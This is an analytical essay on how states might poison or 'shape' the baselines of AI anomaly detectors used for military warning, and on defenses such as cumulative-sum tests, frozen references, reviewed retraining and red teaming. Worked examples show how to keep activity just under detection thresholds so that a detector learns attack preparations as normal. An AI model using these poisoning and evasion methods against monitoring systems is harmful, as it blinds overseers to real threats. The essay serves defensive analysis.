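China's flights near Taiwan use up China's fuel and flying hours as well as Taiwan's, and baseline shaping could take years of extra activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state spends an extra $200 million a year for three years on exercises meant to shape a rival's baseline, and that surprise would be worth $20 billion to it in a war. If the state were certain to attack, the exercises would break even if they raised the chance of surprise by 3 percentage points. If the chance that it ever attacks were only 10 percent, they would have to raise the chance of surprise by 30 points, because the state pays for the exercises whether or not it attacks, but benefits only if it does.

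### Why it might be worth trying

The state may spend much of this money anyway, since armed forces have to train. If only a tenth of the $600 million goes on extra activity, the exercises need to raise the chance of surprise by only 3 percentage points to be worth the cost, even with a 10 percent chance of war.

Exercises, patrols and test launches are also generally lawful, and a state accused of bad intentions can truthfully say that its forces were training. The deception is easy to keep secret too, because thousands of troops can take part in a genuine exercise without knowing that a few planners chose its timing and size to mislead a detector. This fits the US deception doctrine summarized by Ryan and Singer (2025) in *The Future of Deception in War*, under which planners should let as few people as possible know about a deception.

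The state under observation also has better data on its own forces. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that a state can model its forces comprehensively from records of its own operations, while its opponent has to work with noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. They expect AI to help the hider at least as much as the finder, and imagine "fog of war machines" that would plan deceptions automatically. But this advantage doesn't extend to data on the opponent's detector.

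Making the baseline uncertain may also be cheaper than raising activity year after year. Major Charlie Phelps, a US Special Forces officer, suggests in Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die* that deception before a conflict can keep an enemy from building an accurate baseline of friendly forces' patterns of life. He thinks this uncertainty could deter the enemy from striking first. It could also help an attacker if the detector sets its threshold from the spread of past data.

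A hypothetical navy usually has about 20 ships at sea, with a standard deviation of 3. A detector that raises an alert at three standard deviations would accept anything between 11 and 29 ships, so the navy could alternate between 12 and 28 without triggering an alert. Its average would still be 20, but the standard deviation would rise to 8, and after retraining the detector would accept up to 44 ships. A fixed threshold would defeat this method, and an analyst who looked at a graph would probably ask why the fleet kept going in and out of port.

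### What military writers propose and what armed forces do

Several military writers have proposed deceiving an opponent's AI, mostly for purposes other than baseline shaping. Stephan Pikner's 2021 essay in Military Review, a US Army journal, comes fairly close to baseline shaping. He wants specialist teams to record everything that reveals an army unit in peacetime, including radio signals, social media posts and local supply contracts. The army would use these records to mask real units and imitate them with decoys. One stated goal is to influence the data that rivals use to train their targeting programs.

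Pikner, however, wants decoys to produce so many false targets that an enemy switches on hidden radars and moves its missiles out of concealment, where American forces can strike them. He doesn't want rivals to regard attack preparations as normal, so his plan is closer to provoked false alarms, except that it depends on the enemy reacting strongly.

US Army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas recommend giving an enemy's commanders and AI "accurate if misleading data" in Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*. A real exercise held partly for show would fit that description. But their examples, such as the fictitious army the Allies created opposite Calais in 1944, come from wars already under way, and they do not explicitly propose a peacetime campaign. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly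 poison adversaries' AI systems under the law that governs covert action.

Chinese military writers treat an opponent's AI as a target in itself, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a secondhand account of Chinese articles and studies. PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), recommended attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power all at once:

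- Attacks on data include feeding in junk or corrupted examples, and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another.
- Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.
- Attacks on computing power include strikes on data centers and floods of electromagnetic noise.

"Corrupted examples" could include misleading data from peacetime, but the account does not describe repeating an exercise until a detector classifies it as normal. Some PLA analysts recommend almost the opposite, maneuvering in unexpected ways that break the patterns an enemy's AI has learned.

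There is evidence that armed forces practice more ordinary deception. Defense One reports that in a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's AI-assisted targeting system fired at the decoys, revealing where its own guns were. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) says the United States also used deception to hide the time and place of its B-2 strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither case involved changing what a detector had learned to treat as normal. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the US Defense Department has encountered poisoned AI models in its own systems.

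### Acting without seeing the detector

According to Ryan and Singer, NATO's deception doctrine calls for deceptions whose effect the deceiver can verify. A state trying to shape a baseline would find this very difficult because it normally cannot see whether its rival's detector raised an alert and can only watch for a reaction.

Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that a rival's detector has learned to accept a full rehearsal of an attack. It holds five rehearsals and sees no reaction. If the rival visibly reacts to half of its alerts, the chance that the detector still flags rehearsals is about 3 percent. If the rival visibly reacts to only one alert in ten, the chance is about 37 percent. A secretive rival can leave the state very unsure even after years of effort. The rival can also replace the detector at any time without announcing it, and the new one might not be fooled,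 since poison designed for one model failed against a different type in the chemical-plant experiments.

Misleading the detector might not be enough. US doctrine treats the enemy's sensors as a route to the decision-maker, whom a deception must lead to a particular decision. For a surprise attack, that decision would be not to mobilize. A government might still mobilize after hearing from a spy or intercepting an order, as the American and British warnings of 2022 show.

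An opponent can also learn what to look for from peacetime deception. In Military Review, Pikner gives the example of a unit that keeps its radio emissions low on every deployment. An opponent that can no longer rely on radio signals will search for other signs, some of which the unit may be unable to hide in war. Pikner therefore advises against routinely practicing many of the steps that would mask a unit in a crisis. Baseline shaping has the same problem, because it works by repeatedly showing the opponent large parts of a real attack plan.

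Geist and Blumenthal call a deception that its target sees through "worse than useless". If analysts discovered that a series of exercises was meant to mislead them, they would learn which preparations the adversary hoped to hide and have good reason to suspect an attack. The US Army's tactics manual, which Ryan and Singer quote, is more optimistic. It acknowledges that deception takes time and material and involves risk, but claims that history shows it is almost always worthwhile. Failed deceptions may have left few records, which could have inflated both this claim and Whaley's success rate.

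The effects of provoked false alarms are easier to assess. An air force can count the fighters sent to intercept its aircraft, and China could read in the press that Taiwan had stopped scrambling for every flight. The adversary would still not know whether its opponent had stopped believing the warnings or was only saving fuel. The greater danger for the adversary is that its opponent responds by increasing its readiness for war.

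### Able Archer 83 and the VRYAN program

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the move to nuclear war. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. The exercise was annual, but this one came at a tense time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

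The KGB, the Soviet security service, had meanwhile made looking for signs of a sudden nuclear attack an urgent priority for its spies. The effort, known as RYaN or VRYAN from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, included a computer program. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the program in a secret 1990 report. According to a declassified copy from the US National Archives, the KGB wanted the program to measure the balance of strength between the two sides and warn when the Soviet Union had fallen dangerously far behind. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* recounts that the program used more than 40,000 weighted elements and that the board believed Soviet leaders depended heavily on it.

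The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact and found that its observers had watched Able Archer calmly. He describes RYaN as a research project that was nowhere near operational in 1983. He also quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, who said in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one: "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them." But Andropov said this more than two years before the exercise, and in June 1983 he warned an American visitor that war could come through miscalculation.

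Other historians, including Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, also reject the idea of a near-disaster, but many well-known histories of the Cold War accept it. The National Security Archive, a research organization that collects declassified documents, concludes that Soviet leaders were both posturing and genuinely afraid.

Part of the disagreement about VRYAN may come from using one name for several things. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, says that in early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence branch used a computer program that was already several years old to prepare an estimate. The KGB could have had a working program for comparing the two sides' strength while its system for detecting attack preparations was still unfinished. This would not settle how frightened Soviet leaders were in November 1983. Miles's account of that question has the advantage of drawing on records from Warsaw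 Pact officials, although these may not capture everything the officials feared.

If the board was right, a familiar annual exercise did not reassure the people watching it, and a state that deliberately provoked alarms would also risk frightening a nuclear-armed opponent. If Miles is right, the watchers stayed calm, but Andropov's belief that the Americans did not want war could explain this just as well as familiarity could. NATO wasn't trying to condition anyone. VRYAN is also a poor precedent for a learned detector, because none of these accounts describes it as learning what was normal from past activity. A program that scores relative strength would not become less sensitive because an exercise took place every year.

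The dispute is more useful as evidence that an opponent's reaction is hard to judge. In March 1984, more than four months after the exercise, President Ronald Reagan was still asking whether the Soviets were "huffing and puffing" or truly afraid. Four decades later, historians with access to declassified files still have not agreed. An adversary planning an attack would have to judge its opponent's state of mind much sooner and with much less information.

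One side's alert can also alarm the other. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes how the American general Leonard Perroots received warnings during Able Archer that the Soviet Union had gone on high nuclear alert, and chose not to respond. A state that provoked alarms would depend on its own officers to show similar restraint when the opponent's forces went on alert.

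The most attractive target may also be the most dangerous. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect risky automation to appeal most to states that fear a nuclear strike would destroy their ability to retaliate. Such a state might automate more of its warning system, which would give an adversary more to exploit. But it would also have the strongest reason to launch early if an alarm seemed real.

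### Are machines easier to condition than analysts?

A detector with a one-year retraining window has an exact record of that year and nothing from before it, so it cannot detect that activity has tripled over ten years if the rise within each year was small. An analyst's memory is less exact but may include a crisis from 15 years ago, which the analyst could also look up. Analysts also change jobs, and a newcomer may accept the current level of activity as normal because they have seen nothing else.

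A program applies the same rule to every observation. It has no career at stake and no written judgment to defend, which removes one of the problems Heuer found among analysts. But an adversary that knows the rule can calculate how far to go, as in the launcher example. It cannot do this for a group of analysts who disagree with one another.

People are better than machines at using context. Pikner points out that machine learning depends on measurable data, while people can make sense of ambiguous evidence by placing it in context. Horowitz and colleagues likewise describe automation as brittle. An analyst may know that peace talks have just collapsed, but a program that counts aircraft has no data on the talks. Context can also mislead, as it did many analysts in 1973 and 2022.

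An analyst can also ask why activity has risen and request other evidence, which a program that only compares numbers with an average cannot do. The difference is smaller for newer AI systems that can read reports and suggest explanations, but no source cited here tests whether they would look for the cause of a slow trend in military activity.

No experiment cited here directly compares machines with analysts. A detector that retrains automatically is probably easier to mislead than a careful analyst if the adversary knows its settings. If the settings are secret, the analyst may be the easier target, because an adversary can learn much of what a government already believes from speeches and newspapers.

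Most warning systems would combine an anomaly detector with human analysts, who add less protection the more they rely on the detector. Suppose that baseline shaping makes the detector miss 90 percent of attack preparations, and that analysts working separately would miss 60 percent. If their misses are statistically independent, both will miss 54 percent of preparations. But if the analysts assume nothing is wrong whenever the detector raises no alarm, the system will miss 90 percent.

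Horowitz and colleagues call this surrender of judgment automation bias. Pikner expects it to get worse with time, because people's skills may decline while the machine seems to be working, leaving them least able to replace it when it fails. The Cipher Brief's *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory*, an opinion article, adds that analysts can become too certain when a machine's output keeps matching their assumptions. Chinese officers face the same problem. Defense One reports that PLA Daily has warned commanders against depending on technology and recommended simulations where they practice recognizing and overruling bad advice from AI.

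### Drift without a plot

A baseline can move just as far when nobody is trying to move it. For example, an air force might fly 100 patrols a month near a border and add 10 percent a year because it is buying more aircraft. Suppose a detector compares each month with the average of the previous 12 and raises an alert when patrols exceed that average by more than 50 percent. Each month is only about 5 percent above the average, so the detector raises no alert. At the start, 151 patrols in a month would have triggered one. Ten years later, the air force flies about 259 a month, and it could fly nearly 370 without triggering an alert.

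An air force that had never thought about the detector could then jump from 259 patrols a month to 369 without triggering an alert. That increase of 110 is larger than the 100 patrols a month it originally flew. The air force would have paid nothing extra, since it wanted the aircraft and patrols for other reasons. Ordinary growth may therefore be a more likely reason for a detector to miss a surge than a deliberate campaign, although no source cited here measures how often growth has this effect in military warning.

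The defender can also cause the drift. A new satellite that photographs a base twice as often may record more departures even if the base is no busier. An operator may raise a threshold to reduce the workload, or tell the detector to ignore a recurring activity, as the maintainers of the Sigma rules did hundreds of times without any adversary provoking them.

A shifted baseline is therefore weak evidence of deception. If rivals often expand their forces for ordinary reasons and seldom try to mislead a detector, most large shifts will have innocent causes. A government that treated every shift as deception could accuse a rival of preparing a surprise attack because the rival had bought more aircraft. Whatever caused the shift, the government's detector could still miss a real attack.

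## How can a warning system resist both tactics at once?

A baseline that adapts to a rival's ordinary growth will also adapt to a deliberate campaign to shift it. Freezing the baseline prevents this, but false alarms then multiply as the rival's forces change, and the rival can use these alarms to wear down the people who respond to them. A defense against one tactic can therefore make the other more effective. No public source cited here tests a defense against both tactics in a military warning system. Most of the evidence comes from factory quality control and computer security, so applying it to armed forces is an inference.

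The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, discusses military systems directly. It says an adversary could manipulate what a system learns when it is retrained. It warns that an adversary could poison training data by physical means, such as camouflage and deception, even if cyber defenses are strong. It also calls detecting gradual shifts in data a major challenge. These are an expert committee's judgments, not reports of actual attacks.

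### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves that without labels a detector cannot always distinguish harmless change from hostile activity. Imagine 1,000 observations and a threshold that 10 percent of normal activity used to exceed. Now 145 observations exceed it, and there are two possible explanations:

- All 1,000 observations are normal, but normal activity has become busier.
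- Normal activity has not changed. It accounts for 950 observations, of which 95 exceed the threshold as usual. The other 50 are hostile and look exactly like the busiest normal ones.

The detector receives the same data either way. If it must keep false alarms to 10 percent in case everything is normal, it can flag only 100 of the 145. It then catches about 69 percent of the hostile observations, because it cannot tell them from the rest. In general, the largest share it can be sure of catching is

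$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the hostile share of the data. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1 percent, $\kappa$ falls to about 17 percent.

In the worst case, an attack looks exactly like busy peacetime activity. Most attacks would not, but baseline shaping tries to create this case. Labels would solve the problem in Balachandran's setting. A real exercise is already labeled correctly, so analysts need evidence from outside the data about why activity has risen.

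Balachandran also tested fixed and adapting detectors on images, text and documents. A detector calibrated once on old data raised false alarms at 1.94 times the intended rate. Detectors that kept learning from unlabeled data also got worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the score fell by 0.026 for a detector that collected examples of normal data and by 0.163 for one that collected outliers. A peacetime baseline is more like the collection of normal examples, which led to the smaller drop, but the tests didn't include data chosen to mislead the detector.

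### Adding up small departures

A frozen reference with an ordinary threshold misses lasting changes that stay below the threshold. At the imaginary missile base, where 20 launchers are normally in the field and the threshold is a departure of 10, the number could rise to 29 and stay there forever without an alert. A cumulative-sum test closes most of this gap by adding up departures too small to raise an alert on their own.

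The analyst chooses a reference, here 20 launchers, and an allowance for ordinary variation, here 2. Each week the program subtracts both from the count and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 20 - 2).$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's count and $S_t$ is the new total. The program raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. The table compares a harmless, permanent rise to 25 launchers with the fastest campaign against the fading-memory detector.

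| Week | Campaign: launchers out | Running total | Harmless rise: launchers out | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 8 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 | 30.19 | 16.19 | 25 | 6 |
| 3 | 30.38 | 24.57, alarm | 25 | 9 |
| 6 | – | – | 25 | 18 |
| 7 | – | – | 25 | 21, alarm |

Without this test, the campaign would have run for 156 weeks, and by the end the detector would have classed attack preparations as normal. A slower campaign lasts longer but doesn't raise the number of launchers much further before the alarm. If the base sent out 21 launchers a week for five weeks, then 22 for five weeks and so on, the alarm would come in week 22, with 25 launchers in the field.

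Factories use the same test to detect machines slipping out of adjustment. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, calls it more efficient than a single-reading threshold for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. If ordinary counts at the base have a standard deviation of 3, that range is 1.5 to 6 launchers. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift the analyst most wants to detect, so an allowance of 2 suits a rise of 4. With a smaller allowance, the test detects smaller shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones.

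The test can also raise false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports one every 465 observations on average, with an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of five standard deviations. At the base, these settings would mean an allowance of 1.5, an alarm level of 15 and a false alarm about every nine years. They would also catch the rise to 25 in week five instead of week seven. But these figures assume that one week's count doesn't affect the next, which isn't true during an exercise that lasts a month.

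An adversary who knows the settings can still use the allowance. It could send out 30 launchers for two weeks, which brings the total to 16, then return to 20 for eight weeks while the total drains back to zero, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. But over time it cannot average more than 22 launchers without setting off the alarm, whatever pattern it chooses. That is far below the average of 50 that would make 60 launchers look normal. An attack that needed only 32 launchers would be harder to catch, because the total would reach 10 in the first week and set off the alarm only in the second.

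### Who resets the reference?

After the harmless rise to 25, the alarm would sound every week until someone reset the reference. The test detects the rise in activity but not its cause. If the base has received a new unit, an analyst should probably reset the reference to 25. An adversary could supply the same explanation by announcing a new unit, or by building barracks where satellites can photograph them.

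Suppose the analysts accept such an explanation every time. The base raises its activity by 5 launchers, waits seven weeks for the alarm and the reset, and starts again. After six resets, or 42 weeks, the reference is 50. Reaching 50 would have taken 89 weeks against a rolling window with no human involved. Careless approval is worse than having no human involved, because each reset raises the reference and also erases the evidence that the test had built up.

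An adversary can combine the two tactics by keeping activity just high enough to cause an alarm every week, until analysts reset the reference mainly to stop the alarms.

Keeping the original reference permanently and showing it with every reset request would help. A reviewer asked to approve a change from 40 to 45 would then see that the figure had been 20 within the past year. The reviewer should also check whether the system would still flag a real attack under the new reference. After a reset to 25, a week with 60 launchers would still be far outside the threshold, but after a reset to 50 it would not.

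Analysts could also set a ceiling that stays the same when the baseline is reset, such as 50 launchers out at once, and have the system send an alert whenever that number is reached. They would choose the number based on what an attack would require rather than on the base's usual activity. If the base grew until it routinely had 50 launchers out, the ceiling would produce constant alerts.

### Fast and slow baselines side by side

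A warning system does not have to choose between an adaptive baseline and a frozen one. It can run both and compare them:

| Recent baseline | Frozen reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Alert | Activity has changed suddenly |
| No alert | Alert | Activity has changed gradually since the freeze |
| Alert | No alert | Activity has returned to an older level |

The middle row is the trace that either baseline shaping or ordinary growth would leave.

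A cumulative sum can slow baseline shaping even if its reference moves. Suppose the program compares each week at the launcher base with the fading average instead of with 20. The number of launchers can then stay only about two above the average in the long run without setting off an alarm, which raises the average by about two launchers a year. Reaching 50 would take about 15 years instead of three. However, ordinary growth of more than about two launchers a year would also set off the alarm.

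The best evidence for pairing baselines comes from other fields. According to Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), large payment processors routinely run a candidate fraud model alongside the existing one before replacing it. This lets them compare the two models on the same transactions, but the pairing is temporary. In the chemical-plant simulation, the attacker needed far more poisoned sequences when two detectors with different time spans ran together.

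Balachandran tested a related safeguard, a reserve of normal data that later updates could not alter. The detector added a new example to its collection of outliers only if it looked unusual compared with this reserve. In the main tests, wrongly added examples made up at most about 11 percent of the collection, compared with more than 90 percent without the check. But the safeguard did not make the detector better at finding outliers, and its guarantee holds only while normal data still resembles the reserve, which would no longer be true if a rival's military grew.

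A frozen reference can also cause alarm fatigue. After a little over four years, a reference frozen at the start would raise an alert every month for the air force whose patrols grow by 10 percent a year from 100 a month. A better system would show the gap between current activity and the reference on a graph that someone reviews regularly, and raise a new alert only when the gap starts to grow faster.

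### Detecting a shift before learning from it

Analysts can decide whether to accept a change only if they know it has occurred. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built a program that compares an anomaly detector's recent scores with older ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. If that would happen very rarely, the program selects the observations that best explain the shift. People label these and remove any real anomalies, and the program then updates the detector while trying to preserve what is still valid from before.

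They tested it for 18 weeks on computer logs from a power-grid company in China. The table gives the number of false alarms for three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no shift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

No attack caused the shifts. Device B changed gradually as the number of users and their file transfers changed, while device C changed suddenly after a system update. The result shows how much worse a frozen detector can get in four months, and how much a reviewed update can help. Han and colleagues could not measure missed anomalies in this test because they had no record of real ones.

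Their tests on a supercomputer's logs did measure misses. At the first check after the data shifted, the detector raised 2,404 false alarms and missed 135 anomalies. Their method reduced false alarms to 1,491 and misses to 120. A rival method, adapted from malware research, reduced false alarms almost as much, to 1,508, but raised misses to 552. An operator who counted only false alarms would have rated the two methods about equally.

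Delaying an update also worsened the detector's performance. A detector updated at the first check scored about 0.65 at the third, on a combined measure of false alarms and misses where 1 is perfect. One updated a period later scored below 0.45. A slow approval process can therefore leave the detector performing poorly even if the reviewers eventually make the right decision.

Later studies confirm the problem but do not solve its adversarial version. In *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025), shifts in normal data substantially reduced the performance of a detector for networks of linked records on every dataset tested. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, warn that a detector that learns from all new data will absorb anomalies. Their program steers the detector toward learning observations that look clearly normal and away from learning those that look clearly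 abnormal. They report good results on 15 datasets, with shifts they created artificially.

A similar rule would slow a campaign at the launcher base. If the detector still raised alerts at 10 launchers above average but learned only from weeks within 5 of the average, the climb would take 312 weeks instead of 156. The detector would also never learn from a harmless jump of 7 launchers, even though the jump raised no alert.

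Slow campaigns are generally hard for shift detectors to catch. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), abrupt changes are the easiest to detect, while gradual or recurring ones require more sophisticated methods. In Han and colleagues' program, the data accepted in one round becomes the standard for the next, so an attacker might shift the standard a little each round. Also comparing every round with the original data would make this harder. Yang and colleagues showed that attackers can also target drift detectors themselves.

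Some changes leave no trace in the data. Solozobov simulated changes in about 590,000 payment records. His monitors caught every change that altered the recorded features but missed those that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. The military equivalent would be an exercise that looks like earlier ones but is the start of an attack.

### Rules for approving updates

Human review before retraining is already common in computer security. According to *Trident* (2026), the main way to deal with changing malware is to have experts periodically label new samples and then retrain on them.

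Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* gives more specific advice, based on experience from a software project rather than a controlled test. It recommends freezing updates when the data drifts in an unusual way and requiring an analyst to approve any large change. It suggests an automatic warning when an important measurement shifts by more than, say, 20 percent, when drift is faster than in the past, or when several related measurements move together. It also recommends keeping old versions so that operators can restore one.

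The 20 percent rule works only if the rise in the average is measured from a fixed starting point. With the original 20 launchers as that point, the fastest campaign against the fading average would trigger the warning after 21 weeks, when the average passed 24. A rule that compared each week's average with the previous week's would never trigger the warning, because the average rises by less than 1 percent a week.

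Restoring an old baseline is also hard if a campaign has lasted for years. Operators would have to know when the campaign began, and the last clean baseline might be so old that it would cause many false alarms. They could restore it alongside the current one and investigate the differences before relying on either.

### Separating exercises and choosing expensive indicators

If analysts use advance notices to keep exercises in a separate baseline, that baseline needs a frozen reference too. Otherwise an adversary could make each exercise a little larger than the last without triggering an alert.

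A cumulative sum works here too. Suppose exercises at the base usually involve 40 launchers, and the analyst chooses an allowance of 3 and an alarm level of 15. If the next three exercises involve 45, 50 and 55 launchers, the running total rises to 2, 9 and then 21, which sets off the alarm. The test needs few exercises, but if there are only two a year, the alarm comes a year after the first increase. No experiment cited here tests separate baselines for military exercises.

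Analysts can also choose to measure activities that would be expensive for an adversary to make look routine. Suppose, for illustration, that moving extra launchers costs a state $1 million a week and calling up reservists costs $50 million a week. Over 156 weeks, the launchers would cost $156 million and the reservists $7.8 billion. A state that could easily afford the first sum might not be willing to pay the second, or to keep so many people away from their jobs.

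The historical evidence for this approach is mixed. The recall of reservists alarmed American analysts in 1968, but Egypt's repeated call-ups in 1973 suggest that a government that wants surprise badly enough can make even an expensive activity familiar.

Expensive indicators can also miss an attack, because a state might launch a small one with forces that are always ready and never call up reservists. Analysts should therefore treat a costly preparation as strong evidence of danger, without treating its absence as strong evidence of safety.

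### How many sensors should have to agree?

Requiring several sensors to agree is a common way to reduce false alarms, and it has a price. Suppose three independent sensors each detect 90 percent of real events and each raise a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary periods:

| Sensors that must agree | Real events reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | about 3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | about 0.03% |
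| All three | 72.9% | one in a million |

Requiring all three would remove nearly every false alarm but miss more than a quarter of real events. Requiring two is a better compromise in this example because it lowers detection by less than 3 percentage points and makes false alarms about 100 times rarer.

In War on the Rocks, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley described the "silent sensor syndrome" of nuclear-detonation satellites, in which detections are lost because too many sensors must agree. The government has to buy more sensors to make up for this.

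Nuño and Standley blame this partly on a conflict of interest. Companies that supplied the sensors sometimes also decided how the whole system should work, and could require more of their own products. They recommend using an engineer with no financial stake in the equipment. Nuño and Standley have experience in nuclear command and detonation detection and are describing a real military system, but they give no figures for its actual detection rate.

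Warning systems combine sensors based on different physical principles because such sensors are more likely to err independently, as assumed in the table. An infrared satellite might mistake a natural source of heat for a missile, but a detonation sensor is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Shaped behavior breaks that assumption, because every sensor records a real exercise correctly and every baseline incorporates it. Suppose there is an even chance that years of exercises have trained all three detectors to treat attack preparations as normal. Even if one alert is enough to trigger a warning, the system has only about a 50 percent chance of detecting real preparations, and a fourth detector trained on the same exercises will hardly help.

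Requiring sensors to agree is no better at filtering out provoked alarms. The one-in-a-million figure applies to independent faults, but a large, real exercise can set off all three sensors at once. Using different sensors helps mainly against technical errors, so a system facing a deliberate campaign also needs baselines from different periods.

### Testing against a slow campaign

Operators can test how a detector responds to baseline shaping by using a copy. They take several years of stored data, add a gradual rise in activity and let the copy retrain on schedule. At the end they add a full set of attack preparations. They should record how long the rise went unnoticed and whether the copy still flagged the preparations. Testing the detector on today's baseline would miss the problem, because the damage appears only after many updates.

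The National Academies recommend red teams, groups that play the adversary, to find weaknesses that ordinary tests would miss. They also recommend monitoring a system's performance while it is in use and testing it on data kept out of training. But they warn that nobody can test every trigger an adversary might hide in the training data. Passing a red-team test therefore shows only that the detector resists the campaigns the team thought of.

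People are harder to test than programs. Nuño and Standley write that planners script American nuclear exercises months in advance, and that the exercises generally move from political tension to a higher alert and then to war. They want red teams to simulate surprise strikes, cyberattacks and false information that leave crews little time to react. That would train crews for a sudden attack. To prepare for a slow campaign, analysts would need to work with a simulated record that changes over months, without knowing whether it contained a campaign, ordinary growth or nothing unusual.

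Including the harmless cases matters because a team that finds a plot in every test may start to find one in every real expansion. Keeping test data away from live systems also matters. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on real American warning displays, and fighters took off before officers established that the attack was not real.

### Handling the alerts that remain

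Raising the threshold to spare an overworked staff would cause more misses. It is safer to record weak signals and respond to them cheaply.

Suppose analysts follow 12 indicators at a base, and each one crosses a low threshold in 10 percent of ordinary weeks. Sending an alert for every crossing would produce more than one alert a week on average. The program could instead record each crossing and send an alert only when at least five occur in the same week. If the indicators were independent, that would happen by chance about once every four and a half years. Real indicators rise together during exercises, so alerts would be more frequent than this, but still far fewer than with 12 separate alarms.

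Planners can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example, only one alert in 1,050 was real, so dispersing bombers after every alert paid off only if it saved about $1.05 billion when the alert was real. If another satellite photograph cost $10,000 and would reveal the preparations in time, ordering one after each alert would pay off if it saved about $10.5 million when the alert was real. Analysts could afford to check many alerts this way without wearing out aircrews or alarming the rival.

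Repeated alerts about the same activity could go into a single open case. If an adversary provoked 500 alerts with flights near one border, analysts could follow one case instead of reading 500 items, which would leave more time for everything else. The case would still need to show how many alerts it contained and whether their number, location or type had changed, because alerts about a real attack could otherwise be filed in it unnoticed.

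Abstractions Lab advises against suppressing alerts automatically unless analysts can review them. It also recommends recording every decision and showing analysts why the program classified something as normal. A military system could display the past exercises that made this week's activity look ordinary. An analyst might then notice that the exercises all took place in the last two years.

Any rule that silences an alert could also have an end date, so that it doesn't last for years by default, as most of the Sigma exclusions did. If an instruction to ignore night movements at a base expired after six months, someone would have to justify renewing it. Busy reviewers might renew it without much thought, so each analyst could spend part of the day checking a random sample of the silenced alerts. An adversary could still hide among them, but could not know which ones an analyst would open.
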